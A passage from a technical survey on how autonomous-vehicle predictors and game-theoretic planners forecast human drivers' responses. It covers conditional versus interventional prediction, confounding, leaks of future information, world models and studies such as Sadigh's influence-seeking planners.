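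Long-run adaptation can make a predictor look more accurate as the street becomes more dangerous. Suppose pedestrians on the invented street have learned from other companies' AVs that AVs stop, and the share who step out in front of an AV holding its speed has risen from 10% to 30%. Predictor A still forecasts 34%, and its vehicle still doesn't brake. Its error while driving falls from 24 points to 4, although three times as many people step in front of the vehicle. A simulator built on the old habits would still show 10% stepping out.

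## Can a predictor say what people would do if the vehicle acted differently?

A planner choosing between braking and holding its speed needs a prediction of how a pedestrian would respond to each. A recording shows only the response to the action the driver took. Drivers also choose their actions partly by judging what other people are about to do, so the people they brake for may differ from the people they don't brake for.

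With $h$ for the recent history of the scene, $a$ for the ego vehicle's path and $y$ for what the other person does, there are three forecasts a predictor could make:

$$\text{passive: } P(y\mid h)\qquad \text{conditional: } P(y\mid h,a)\qquad \text{interventional: } P(y\mid h,\mathrm{do}(a))$$

Passive prediction forecasts what others do without using the ego vehicle's future path. Conditional prediction forecasts what others do given that we see the ego vehicle follow path $a$. With unlimited recordings, we could estimate this by finding every case in which the history was $h$ and the vehicle took path $a$, and counting how often people did each thing. Interventional prediction forecasts what others do if we make the ego vehicle follow path $a$, whatever the driver would have chosen.

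The do-operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets the path from outside, as a coin toss might, so the path no longer depends on whatever usually leads a driver to choose it. Everything else in the situation works as before.

A planner chooses the vehicle's path, so it needs the interventional forecast, which is another name for the response $r(y\mid h,a)$. The conditional forecast can replace it only when the recorded action carries no information about the world beyond what the history already contains (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*).

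### Conditional prediction at Waymo

In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict what agent B will do if the vehicle takes action X. They used 19 million scenes from in-house recordings, equal to 18 years of continuous driving. For each training example, they picked one vehicle at random and had the network forecast the others over 15 seconds. They supplied the chosen vehicle's actual future path in 95% of examples and withheld it in the rest, so that the network could also make passive predictions.

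Giving the network the path reduced its average displacement error (ADE), weighted by the probability of each forecast path, by about 10%, from 3.49 to 3.14 metres. The error of the closest of six paths fell by only 3%, which suggests the extra information mostly helped the network choose between paths it would have proposed anyway. On Argoverse, a public benchmark, the improvement was about 1%.

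The researchers also defined an interactivity score, which measures how much one vehicle's path reveals about another's:

$$I = \sum_a P(a\mid h)\sum_y P(y\mid h,a)\,\log_2\frac{P(y\mid h,a)}{P(y\mid h)}$$

The mutual information between two vehicles' paths measures how much knowing one path reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero if the paths are unrelated. Tolstaya and colleagues used it to pick out the vehicles that mattered most for forecasting the AV's path. This method did better than picking the nearest vehicles when they kept up to four vehicles, and worse when they kept more.

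Two drivers can have a high score without influencing each other. One high-scoring pair was two cars slowing down side by side because a traffic light had changed. Suppose a light turns red in half of all recordings, just after the forecast begins, and both cars always brake for it. Each car's path then fully reveals whether the other brakes, so the score is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome, although neither driver reacts to the other. A planner that treated the conditional forecast as a prediction of how the other driver would respond would conclude that it could stop the neighbouring car by braking.

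Tolstaya and colleagues acknowledged that their model can't distinguish correlation from causation, but researchers soon used conditional predictors in planners anyway. The planner in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) generates 10 to 30 candidate paths, forecasts everyone else's movements for each one and scores the results for speed, comfort and risk. Its choices were closer to those of human drivers when it used conditional forecasts than when it used passive ones. But human drivers' choices already reflect what they could see of other people's intentions, so the closer match doesn't show that the forecasts capture cause and effect.

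### Cues that the recording leaves out

Suppose half the drivers in a busy lane would make room for a car that pushes in. A human driver waiting to merge can often tell which ones would by a glance or a nod that the recording doesn't capture. This driver pushes in front of 80% of those who would make room and 5% of those who wouldn't. Nobody makes room unless a car pushes in.

In 1,000 recorded encounters, the driver pushes in 400 times in front of people who yield and 25 times in front of people who don't.

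| Forecast | Calculation | Chance that the other driver makes room |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 400 of 1,000 encounters | 40% |
| Conditional on a push | 400 of 425 pushes | 94% |
| Interventional, with a forced push | 500 of 1,000 encounters | 50% |

A planner that relies on the conditional forecast will expect about 6 refusals in every 100 pushes but get 50. More recordings of the same kind would make the 94% estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

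Statisticians call this confounding. Something missing from the data, here the other driver's willingness to yield, affects both the action and the response. If we write $u$ for that willingness, and assume that $h$ and $u$ together cover everything on which the merging driver acted, the two forecasts are

$$P(y\mid h,a)=\sum_u P(y\mid h,a,u)\,P(u\mid h,a)$$

$$P(y\mid h,\mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_u P(y\mid h,a,u)\,P(u\mid h)$$

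The two forecasts differ only in the weight they give each kind of driver. In the conditional forecast, the push counts as evidence that the other driver is willing to yield, which raises the share of willing drivers from 50% to 94%. If a planner makes the vehicle push in, the push isn't evidence about the other driver, so the share should stay at 50%.

If the recordings contained $u$, a developer could calculate the interventional forecast from the second formula, which is known as backdoor adjustment. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds an approximate version of this adjustment into a driving network, using a learned dictionary of typical driving contexts in place of $u$. It applies the adjustment to the vehicle's own planning, not to its forecasts of how others respond. A dictionary learned from recordings also can't recover information that no sensor picked up, such as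 a nod.

### Two cars heading for the same point

A conditional forecast can fail even when the data leave nothing out. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) simulates a human-driven car and a robot car approaching a point where their paths cross. Both start 15 metres from the crossing point, the human at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5. The human driver follows a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, with random variation in acceleration. The car that would reach the crossing point sooner at its current speed has the right of way, and the other aims to stop at that point. At first the human has the right of way, because the human would arrive in 1.9 seconds and the robot in 3.0.

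The robot plans to accelerate at 5 metres per second squared until it reaches 10 metres per second. The researchers found the conditional forecast by simulating both cars driving like humans and calculating what the human does when the robot car happens to follow this aggressive path. They found what would really happen by making the robot follow the path regardless of what the human did. They ran 10,000 simulations and compared the results over 2 seconds.

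In the conditional forecast, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot carried out the plan, the human sometimes didn't yield, and there were collisions. Even when the human yielded, they began braking much later than forecast.

With these starting values, the human has little time to react. If the human holds 8 metres per second, the robot gains the right of way only after 0.75 seconds, when the human is 9 metres from the point. Stopping in that distance takes braking of about 3.6 metres per second squared, more than twice the comfortable braking rate in the driver model. If the human doesn't brake, the two cars reach the point about an eighth of a second apart.

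The conditional forecast goes wrong because a robot car that drove like a human would normally have given way. It could have kept accelerating only if the human had happened to slow down first. The robot's complete path therefore implies that the human braked early, so the forecast describes a human who brakes as if they knew the robot's plan in advance.

This leaks future information, because the ego vehicle's later movements affect the forecast of what others do earlier. It differs from confounding because both cars' positions and speeds are known at the start, and no glance or nod is missing. In the merging example, the error is already present at the push, and hiding the rest of the path from the predictor wouldn't fix it. A predictor can have both problems, and fixing one doesn't fix the other.

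### A test for the leak

People can't react to something the vehicle hasn't done yet, so in an interventional forecast, their behaviour over the next 2 seconds can't depend on the vehicle's path after that. Tang and colleagues turned this into a test that needs only recordings. They divide the vehicle's future path into time segments and measure how much each one improves the forecast of people's behaviour during the first segment.

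They divide the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each contributor adds to every combination of the others. Suppose a predictor's error over the first 2 seconds is 1.00 metre without the real path, 0.90 with only the first segment, 0.94 with only the second and 0.86 with both. The first segment reduces the error by 0.10 metres alone and by 0.08 when added to the second, so its Shapley value is 0.09. The second segment reduces it by 0.06 alone and by 0.04 when added to the first, so its value is 0.05. In an interventional predictor, the second segment's value would be zero.

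The researchers tested Trajectron++, a well-known predictor, on the nuScenes driving dataset. They split the ego vehicle's 6-second path into three equal segments and replaced the segments they left out with samples from a version of the predictor that wasn't given the path. Trajectron++ has three inputs for this path. One supplies it step by step as the forecast advances, another is used only during training, and the third summarises the whole path before the forecast begins, which lets later movements influence earlier predictions. The table gives the Shapley values with and without this summary, for the error in people's predicted positions at the end of the first 2 seconds.

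| Version of Trajectron++ | Ego path at 0–2 s | Ego path at 2–4 s | Ego path at 4–6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0332 | 0.0117 | 0.0109 |
| Without the third route | 0.0156 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

In the original, about 40% of the improvement came from future parts of the path. This is only about 2 centimetres on average, though it varied greatly between scenes. Close interactions are a small part of real traffic, so an average could hide larger errors in the few scenes where a planner most needs the forecast. Tang and colleagues note that the consequences are hard to measure without driving.

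Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. A predictor that ignored the ego vehicle would pass, and so would one that had learned the 94% in the merging example.

### Why accuracy on recordings rewards the wrong forecast

The drivers in a recording chose their actions while reacting to everyone else, so the outcomes follow the conditional distribution. A perfect conditional predictor will therefore score better on recordings than a perfect interventional one. In the merging example, people made room in 94% of recorded pushes. Log loss is a standard score that penalises a predictor for giving a low probability to what happened. It averages 0.32 bits per push for a forecast of 94%, and 1 bit for a forecast of 50%, the interventional probability that a planner needs.

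On real data, Tang and colleagues found this clearly on only one of three scores. Compared with a version that received no ego path, the leaking Trajectron++ improved a likelihood score by 13.4% and the repaired version by 4.8%. On the two distance scores, the repaired version did as well or very slightly better.

Stronger evidence comes from Waymo's *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), which generates motion in half-second steps, each depending only on everyone's earlier steps. To forecast responses to a plan, the researchers fix one road user's steps and let the model generate the others'. They also tried a version that leaked the whole plan from the start. Compared with passive prediction, the step-by-step version improved the main accuracy score by 3.7% and the leaking version by 8.2%.

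Seff and colleagues attribute the better scores largely to forecasts that would make no sense as reactions. For example, when a car is stopped behind another in recordings, it usually moves off because the one ahead has moved. If an AV in that position plans to drive forward, a leaking predictor will forecast that the car ahead moves too, and the plan will look safe. But the AV's movement doesn't make the other car go, so the AV would run into the back of it.

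### Generating responses one step at a time

A model that generates everyone's movements step by step contains two kinds of probability, one for the ego vehicle's next step and one for everybody else's. Conditioning on a plan uses the first kind as evidence about the other people. Intervening discards it and keeps only

$$P(y_{1:T}\mid h,\mathrm{do}(a_{1:T}))=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid h,\,y_{<t},\,a_{<t})$$

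where $y_{<t}$ and $a_{<t}$ are the steps before time $t$. In practice, the developer overwrites the ego vehicle's step with the planned one each time and carries on. The formula assumes that nobody reacts within a step. Seff and colleagues consider half-second steps short enough, because drivers generally need at least that long to lift off the accelerator when the car ahead brakes. It also assumes that there are no hidden cues.

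Planners that compare branching plans need a similar condition, which *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023) calls causal consistency. If two plans are identical for 2 seconds and then differ, the forecasts of what other people will do should also be identical for those 2 seconds. A predictor that works stage by stage satisfies this if any random choices it makes are the same for both plans until the plans differ.

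*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a predictor that forecasts by running a small traffic simulation. A learned driver model controls every vehicle except the autonomous one, updating its acceleration and steering every 0.2 seconds. The model learned by trial and error to drive so that a second network couldn't distinguish it from the drivers in 931 minutes of recordings from roundabouts, junctions and merges. After 10 seconds its typical position error was 13.6 metres, only slightly better than the 14.4 metres of a model that copied recorded actions. But its forecasts were much more coherent, with a collision rate of 0.65% against 10.61% for the copying model.

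In one example, two cars at an all-way stop want to turn into the same road. If the first one goes, the simulated second driver slows down for it. When Konstantinidis and colleagues made the first car brake for 5 seconds instead, the second driver crossed, and a third could set off earlier as well. A planner would want the forecasts to differ in this way. However, the researchers could check only the first forecast against the recording, in which the first car went. Their method also requires each vehicle's route in advance, and they left out pedestrians and cyclists.

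Step-by-step forecasts have improved driving in simulation. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) uses the traffic model SMART and overwrites the ego vehicle's steps with each of five candidate manoeuvres. The paper calls this "exact conditioning", though in Pearl's terms it is an intervention within the model. In 30 difficult lane-change scenes, using forecasts that ignored the plan lowered the driving score from 89.1 to 84.7, mostly because the vehicle made less progress. In a broader set of hard scenes, ignoring the plan made almost no difference. A planner seems to benefit from forecasting responses mainly when it needs somebody to make room, but 30 scenes is a small sample, and the other drivers were simulated.

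None of these designs deals with confounding. In the merging example, the push comes before the response, so a step-by-step model can follow the order of events and still learn that 94% of pushes succeed. Seff and colleagues say they don't claim to model causal relationships, because observational data may contain unobserved confounders.

### World models that respond to the vehicle

A world model is a network that generates what happens next, often as video, from the recent past and a chosen action. Developers want to use these models to test manoeuvres that nobody has driven. Many earlier models needed the future paths of all other vehicles as input, so the simulated traffic couldn't react to a new manoeuvre.

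*CausalDrive* (Yan, Zheng et al., 2026) generates video in short chunks at 12 frames per second. Each chunk depends on earlier chunks and on the ego vehicle's actions so far, which prevents the leak. A text prompt sets how people behave. If the ego vehicle noses into a junction, for example, the same scene can continue with others politely yielding or aggressively rushing through. A developer can therefore choose the $u$ that was hidden in the merging example. They could check that a plan is safe with both kinds of driver, but to forecast how often a push will succeed, they would also need to know that half the drivers are willing to yield, and the prompt doesn't supply that number.

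*ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first estimates where other road users will go and then generates video to match. Its estimates had an ADE of 1.03 metres on Waymo recordings and 0.73 metres on nuPlan, which was 9.6% and 25.5% lower than those of Cosmos3, the next best model. But ReactDrive receives the ego vehicle's entire planned path at once, so its estimate for any moment can draw on later parts of the path. Information could therefore leak in a similar way to Trajectron++, and such a leak would lower ADE on recordings. The model also produces only one estimate for each plan, so it can't represent a driver who might or might not yield.

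ReactDrive and a rival model, *BirdDreams* (2026), both did well when people compared videos. Participants preferred ReactDrive's reactions in 96% of 623 comparisons with five other models. Viewers are good at spotting cars that vanish or drive through each other, but they can't judge from seeing one driver make room whether drivers would do so 50% or 94% of the time.

#### What would have happened in this particular case?

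After a crash, an investigator may ask whether the same pedestrian would have been hit if the vehicle had braked earlier. Pearl treats this as a separate kind of question, a counterfactual, because answering it requires using what happened as evidence about the people involved. If half of drivers would make room when the vehicle pushes in, the interventional forecast is 50%. That forecast is wrong for a driver who was recorded refusing to make room, even if the question is what they would have done had the vehicle pushed in slightly later, because the recording shows that they belong to the unwilling half.

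Zhang and colleagues tested two world models on 186 such questions in the CARLA simulator, where they could rerun the same scene with a different ego action. The models received the history and the new action but not the rest of the recording, and they often left out a car that had emerged from a side street. They scored 0.38 and 0.31 on a scale from 0 (the event is missing) to 1 (it is fully reproduced). When the researchers carried over evidence from the rest of the recording, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. The researchers used fixed scripts for the other vehicles, reasoning that people have little time to react in the second or so that each test covers. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model retains the particular event, not whether it predicts reactions to the ego vehicle.

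### Actions that human drivers rarely take

Even if better sensors captured the missing glance, so that a model could separate willing drivers from unwilling ones, the 1,000 recorded encounters would contain only 25 pushes in front of unwilling drivers. If all 25 refused to make room, the true yielding rate in that group could still plausibly be as high as 11%. If the human driver never pushed in front of unwilling drivers, there would be no data on how they respond, and backdoor adjustment could not estimate that response. A predictor would still return a forecast for such a push, but it would have to extrapolate from other situations.

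Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, add that the events that matter most for safety are rare. An AV has to predict how people will respond when it brakes unusually late or enters a gap that most drivers would refuse, but careful drivers rarely do either, so there are few examples to learn from.

A planner makes the problem worse because it searches for the plan with the best forecast. If each of 30 candidate paths had an independent 5% chance of being wrongly forecast as safe, there would be a 79% chance of at least one such error, and the planner would tend to choose that path. Distelzweig and colleagues saw a milder form of this. Their planner forecasts how people will respond to each candidate path and then adjusts the path, assuming that people respond to the general manoeuvre and not to its exact details. When the researchers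 removed the penalty for moving away from the original path, the vehicle made more progress, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by more than 6 points. Tang and colleagues recommend a detector that warns the planner when a proposed path is unlike anything in the training data.

Simulators can supply the missing actions. *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) ran each of 606 situations in CARLA once with the original driving and 12 times with different amounts of braking, acceleration or steering for 2.5 seconds. A model trained on these runs got better at ranking the alternatives. But when the researchers added a rule to reject any action that might bring the vehicle too close to others, the forecasts were so uncertain that the rule rejected every alternative. The researchers don't claim exact causal effects, partly because they restarted each route from the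 beginning, so conditions may not have been identical at the moment of the change. The results also depend on how realistically CARLA's road users respond.

Recordings of AVs driving themselves could help with confounding. A human driver may act on a nod that no sensor recorded, but software acts only on its inputs, which a company can store. If the predictor receives all the inputs the driving software used, the vehicle's choice adds no information about the other person, and the conditional and interventional forecasts agree. But many predictors receive only a summary, such as positions and speeds. If the driving software also used camera images, confounding would remain. Software also tends to make the same choice in the same situation, so its recordings may contain few alternatives to compare.

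Choosing the vehicle's actions at random, as Soni and Fox's slow test vehicle did, would show how people react to the alternatives, and random choices reveal nothing about the other person beyond what the software had already taken into account. A robotaxi could choose at random when two actions are equally safe, for example by starting to brake half a second earlier on some approaches to a crosswalk. No responsible developer would have a vehicle randomly push into gaps in front of unwilling drivers, so forecasts for the riskiest manoeuvres will have to come from simulation or from assumptions about what those drivers want.

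## Can game-theoretic planners anticipate how people will respond?

A planner can forecast how another driver will respond by assuming what that driver wants, such as to keep moving without crashing, and working out which action would best achieve it. Game theory studies choices like these, in which each person's best action depends on what the other does. A planner can make such forecasts even for manoeuvres that recordings rarely contain.

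The best-known planner of this kind comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argued that a vehicle that predicts other cars' paths and then keeps clear of them will drive defensively and be hard for others to read. Their planner predicts how each possible plan would change a nearby driver's behavior, and it can choose a plan to bring about that change.

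### Planning through the other driver's reply

Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, gives the method in full. Let $x_0$ be the current positions and speeds, $u_R$ the steering and acceleration that the ego vehicle plans for the next few moments, and $u_H$ the human driver's steering and acceleration. $R_H$ scores how good the outcome is for the driver, and $R_R$ scores how good it is for the vehicle. The planner solves two problems, one inside the other:

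$$u_H^*(x_0,u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0,u_R,u_H)$$

$$u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R} R_R\bigl(x_0,\,u_R,\,u_H^*(x_0,u_R)\bigr)$$

The first line finds the driver's best reply to a given plan. The second finds the plan that scores best once the driver has replied. The planner has to work out the driver's reply again for each plan it considers.

$R_H$ is a weighted sum of features such as speed, position in the lane and closeness to other cars. The weights come from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the weights that make a person's recorded driving close to the best choice available. The researchers recorded this driving in a simulator.

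An invented merge shows how the two problems fit together. The ego vehicle moves a fraction $m$ of the way into the next lane, and the driver there brakes at $b$ metres per second squared. To keep a comfortable gap, the driver would have to brake at $3m$. Suppose the scores are

$$R_H=-b^2-2(3m-b)^2 \qquad\qquad R_R=4m-2(3m-b)^2$$

Both the driver and the vehicle lose if the gap is tight. The driver also loses by braking, and the vehicle gains by moving over. If the vehicle moves a fraction $m$ of the way over, the driver's best reply is to brake at $b=2m$ metres per second squared. The vehicle's score is then $4m-2m^2$, which is highest at $m=1$, so the vehicle moves all the way over and the driver brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If the planner treated the driver as an obstacle that never brakes, the score would be $4m-18m^2$, which is highest at $m=1/9$, and the vehicle would barely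 leave its lane.

With realistic scores, there is no simple formula for the reply. The planner instead calculates how the reply would change if the plan changed slightly. At the driver's best reply, the slope of $R_H$ with respect to $u_H$ is zero, and it has to stay zero as the plan changes. This gives

$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}$$

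In the merge, the slope is $-(-6)^{-1}\times 12=2$, which matches $b=2m$. The planner uses this slope to improve its plan in small steps. It then carries out only the first action and plans again.

A poster by Sadigh and colleagues on this work contrasts two planners in a similar merge. When the planner treated the human-driven car as a moving obstacle, the vehicle merged behind it. When the planner predicted that the driver would brake, the vehicle merged ahead. The researchers also rewarded the vehicle for particular effects on the driver, which produced movements that nobody had programmed as signals. The vehicle blocked two lanes to make the driver move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the driver would go first.

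### Does the driver know the vehicle's plan?

The driver's best reply depends on all of $u_R$, so the model assumes that the driver knows what the vehicle is about to do. Sadigh acknowledges that a real person would have to guess this from the vehicle's previous movements. The planner uses the true plan in place of the guess because people can usually predict a vehicle's movements over a short period.

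The modelled driver can start braking for the autonomous vehicle's swerve before the swerve begins. This resembles the leak of future information in conditional forecasts, but the planner doesn't treat its own path as evidence that the driver will yield.

The model also assumes that the driver is paying attention and responds in the best possible way. In the hypothetical merge, a driver looking at a phone may not brake at all. The vehicle's score for moving all the way over is then −14 instead of the 2 that the planner predicted.

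### Testing the planner on ten drivers

Ten licensed drivers tried the system in a simple two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the planner scored only the vehicle's own speed and safety. In the other condition, it also scored an effect on the driver.

When the planner rewarded the vehicle for slowing the driver down, the vehicle merged ahead and people drove significantly slower ($F(1,160)=228.54$, $p<0.0001$). People also moved left or right as planned, and significantly more of them went first at the intersection when the vehicle's plan was to get them to do so.

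These p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 160 in the first test reflects repeated measurements of the same ten people, so the result is much less certain for drivers in general. The study also compared two goals for the vehicle, not two ways of forecasting the driver. Most people brake when a car merges just in front of them, whatever planner it uses. People's speeds changed in the predicted direction but didn't match those of the modelled driver. A planner with a rough model could therefore cause a reaction, but the study doesn't establish that it could forecast one precisely.

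Sadigh also notes that the planner handled only one human driver at a time and would need a longer planning horizon and more emphasis on safety before anyone used it on a road.

### Nudging a driver to see what happens

The first planner used the same weights for everyone, but some drivers brake for a merging car and others don't. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, added a way to find out. The planner keeps a probability $b(\varphi)$ for each type of driver $\varphi$, such as attentive or distracted, and updates it after seeing what the driver does. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy $H(b)=-\sum_\varphi b(\varphi)\log b(\varphi)$ and rewards the vehicle for reducing it:

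$$r_R = H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})+\lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

Here $r_{\text{goal}}$ is the ordinary driving score, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

Suppose the planner assigns a 50% chance that the driver is attentive, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the vehicle stays in its lane, attentive and distracted drivers behave much the same, so the planner learns little. Suppose that when the vehicle edges towards the driver's lane, 90% of attentive drivers slow down but only 10% of distracted ones do. A driver who slows is attentive with probability 90%, and the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. In the invented merge, moving all the way over beats staying in lane only if that probability is above 87.5%, so merging becomes the better choice once the driver slows.

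Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in the simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The planner identified both states significantly better when the vehicle nudged, braked or inched forward to test the driver than when it only observed. However, the researchers created the "distracted" model by taking the ordinary driver's weights and making collision avoidance less important, instead of deriving it from distracted people's driving.

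In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) combined the two planners and showed that probing could also reveal a driver's intentions. In one simulation that Sadigh describes, the vehicle slowed and moved aside to find out whether the driver wanted to merge. The driver merged sooner as a result, although the planner was not rewarded for helping.

Probing can also be dangerous. Sadigh reports that the ordinary driving score was not always enough to keep the vehicle safe during these experiments. The vehicle sometimes came dangerously close to the human-driven car, and there were collisions in the simulator.

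### Four forecasts for one merge

The planner's forecast depends on its assumptions about how people reason, as well as about what they want. Suppose the vehicle can push in or wait, and a human driver can hold speed or yield. Each gets 1 for going first and 0 for giving way, but if both go, each loses 10.

| Type of reasoning | Assumption | Forecast for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Leader-follower, or Stackelberg | The vehicle commits to a plan, and the driver sees it and makes the best reply | Yields every time |
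| Nash equilibrium | Neither could do better by changing their own choice alone | Yields, holds, or holds 1 time in 11 |
| Bounded-depth reasoning | People think only a fixed number of steps about each other | Yields after one step, holds after two |
| Quantal response equilibrium | People usually choose the better option but sometimes don't, and allow for each other's errors | Yields about 68% of the time |

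The game has three Nash equilibria. The vehicle can push in while the driver yields, or the driver can keep going while the vehicle waits. They can also choose at random, each going with probability 1/11, which makes going and yielding equally good for the other. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur.

To model bounded-depth reasoning, we first have to specify what a road user does without thinking about the other. Suppose they go. A driver who thinks one step ahead expects the autonomous vehicle to go, and so yields. A driver who thinks two steps ahead expects the vehicle to think one step ahead and wait, and so keeps going.

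In quantal response, the chance of holding depends on how much better it is than yielding:

$$P(\text{hold})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-\lambda\,(U_{\text{hold}}-U_{\text{yield}})\bigr)}$$

Here $U$ is the expected value of each option and $\lambda$ measures how sensitive people are to the difference. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in the probing formula. At $\lambda=0$ people are equally likely to choose either option, and the 68% in the table comes from $\lambda=0.3$. If the vehicle has visibly committed to pushing in, the same formula gives a 95% chance that the driver yields. A planner that relied on the leader-follower forecast would then expect every driver to yield, but about 5 in 100 would refuse.

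Sadigh rejected Nash equilibrium partly because it takes too much computation and partly because people don't solve games in everyday tasks. It is also unclear which equilibrium to choose. Leader-follower play avoids this choice by giving the vehicle the first move, but a real driver can also try to lead. For example, the driver may speed up to close the gap before the vehicle has committed, in which case the vehicle's best reply is to wait.

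### Longer plans and considerate drivers

*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2019) uses two planners to help the vehicle look further ahead. The first solves a simplified game over a longer period, in which the vehicle and the human driver can keep responding to each other. The second, more detailed planner chooses the vehicle's movements over a short period and uses the solution to the longer game to judge whether they leave the vehicle in a good position. This matters for manoeuvres such as overtaking, where the benefit may come only after the short plan ends.

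In *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues allowed drivers to differ in how much they care about others. Psychologists call this social value orientation and express it as an angle $\theta$:

$$\text{value to the driver}=\cos\theta\times\text{own reward}+\sin\theta\times\text{other's reward}$$

A purely selfish driver has an angle of 0°, and one who values both rewards equally has an angle of 45°. In the merge above, if exactly one of the driver and the vehicle goes first, letting the vehicle in is worth $\sin\theta$ to the driver and going first is worth $\cos\theta$, so the driver prefers to let the vehicle in if the angle is above 45°.

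Schwarting and colleagues estimated each driver's angle, which represents how considerate they are, from how they drove, and reported that this reduced errors in predicting human paths by 25%. They validated the method on recorded human traffic, so the result is evidence that considerateness helps explain how people drive around each other. However, people might be more or less considerate toward an AV than toward another person.

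Recent tests with people have mostly used simulators or indoor robots. Scarì and colleagues used a driving simulator to study how people merge with a vehicle driven by an interaction-aware controller, with merges between two human drivers as a baseline. They measured, among other things, how safe people felt and how they perceived the other vehicle's driving. If researchers measured only speed and who went first, a planner that merges quickly because it frightens people into braking could look successful.

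### Is a lane change a game of chicken?

The payoffs in the merge above are invented, and they make it a game of chicken, like the crosswalk game. In *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) tried to infer payoffs from 7,636 completed lane changes in Waymo's public recordings. A human driver moved in ahead of the Waymo vehicle in 1,706 of them, the Waymo vehicle moved in ahead of a human driver in 533, and the rest involved only human drivers.

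They first used a clustering algorithm to sort the entering vehicles into two groups, based on features such as how sharply the vehicles turned and how long they took. They labelled the gentler group "cooperative" and the other "defective". They did the same for the vehicles behind, treating those that slowed to make room as cooperative. By this measure, 69.0% of the AVs that changed lanes were cooperative, compared with 57.9% of the human drivers. The figures for the vehicles behind were 33.1% and 26.1%.

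Chung and colleagues then assumed that both vehicles chose according to a quantal response equilibrium, and looked for the payoffs that best explained the vehicles' choices. The payoffs depended on 11 measurements from just before the lane change, such as the gaps and relative speeds. They set the payoff to zero when both vehicles defected. This gave them a payoff table for every lane change, and they checked each table for a social dilemma, in which cooperation is better for both vehicles but at least one has a reason to defect.

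There are three main kinds. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In a Stag Hunt, cooperating is best if the other player cooperates but risky if they don't. Chicken has the same structure as the crosswalk game, with defecting corresponding to going first.

About 4% of the lane changes were social dilemmas for the entering driver, and about 11% were for the driver behind. Most of these were Prisoner's Dilemmas or Stag Hunts. Only 4 were games of Chicken for the entering driver, and only 54 were for the driver behind.

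The study includes only successful lane changes, so it doesn't show that drivers rarely play chicken over a gap. If the driver behind speeds up and the one trying to change lanes gives up, the attempt isn't counted, so some of the clearest contests are missing. Chung and colleagues recommend studying failed attempts too.

The method also can't fully determine the payoffs. Suppose we add 5 to the entering driver's payoff whenever the driver behind cooperates, whatever the entering driver does. Both options improve equally, so the model predicts the same choices. But the test for a social dilemma checks whether mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, and the extra 5 can change the result. The 4% and 11% therefore depend partly on payoffs that can't be inferred from the drivers' choices.

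Chung and colleagues present their work mainly as a method because the Waymo data contain inaccuracies, and they acknowledge that the labels "cooperative" and "defective" are open to interpretation. Their model predicted the overall number of cooperative choices well, but individual encounters only moderately well. Its F1 score averaged 0.48 across the four possible outcomes (a perfect score is 1).

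### When people meet the same planner again

A planner with a fixed $R_H$ predicts the same human response to the same plan every time. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) tested whether people keep responding the same way. Participants earned points for making progress without crashing on a simulated road they shared with an AV. The AV used leader-follower planning, with a reward for slowing the participants down. Each participant interacted with the AV 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout.

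Forty-five people watched the start of each encounter online and chose what to do from a menu. By the end, they passed the AV significantly more often than at the start, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded to begin with. Another ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and made significantly more progress in their last encounters than in their first. These drivers had practised without the AV until they reached expert scores, so getting used to the simulator probably doesn't explain much of the change.

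The experiment is good evidence that people can learn to get around a predictable planner, but it gave them an unusually strong reason to do so, because the AV gained only by making them lose points. Sadigh had warned that the leader-follower model would not work well in adversarial situations. A driver who loses only half a second by letting an AV merge has much less reason to work out how to stop it. All 36 encounters also took place within one experiment, so the results don't show how habits change over months.

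Sagheb and colleagues proposed making the robot less predictable. In one version, the planner rewards it for keeping people unsure whether it cares about avoiding collisions. They tested this with a drone that repeatedly crossed the path of 11 people walking across a room. The unpredictable drone sometimes gave way early and sometimes late, and it spent significantly less time backing away from people than the ordinary one. People seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the ordinary drone, but this change was not statistically significant ($p=0.09$).

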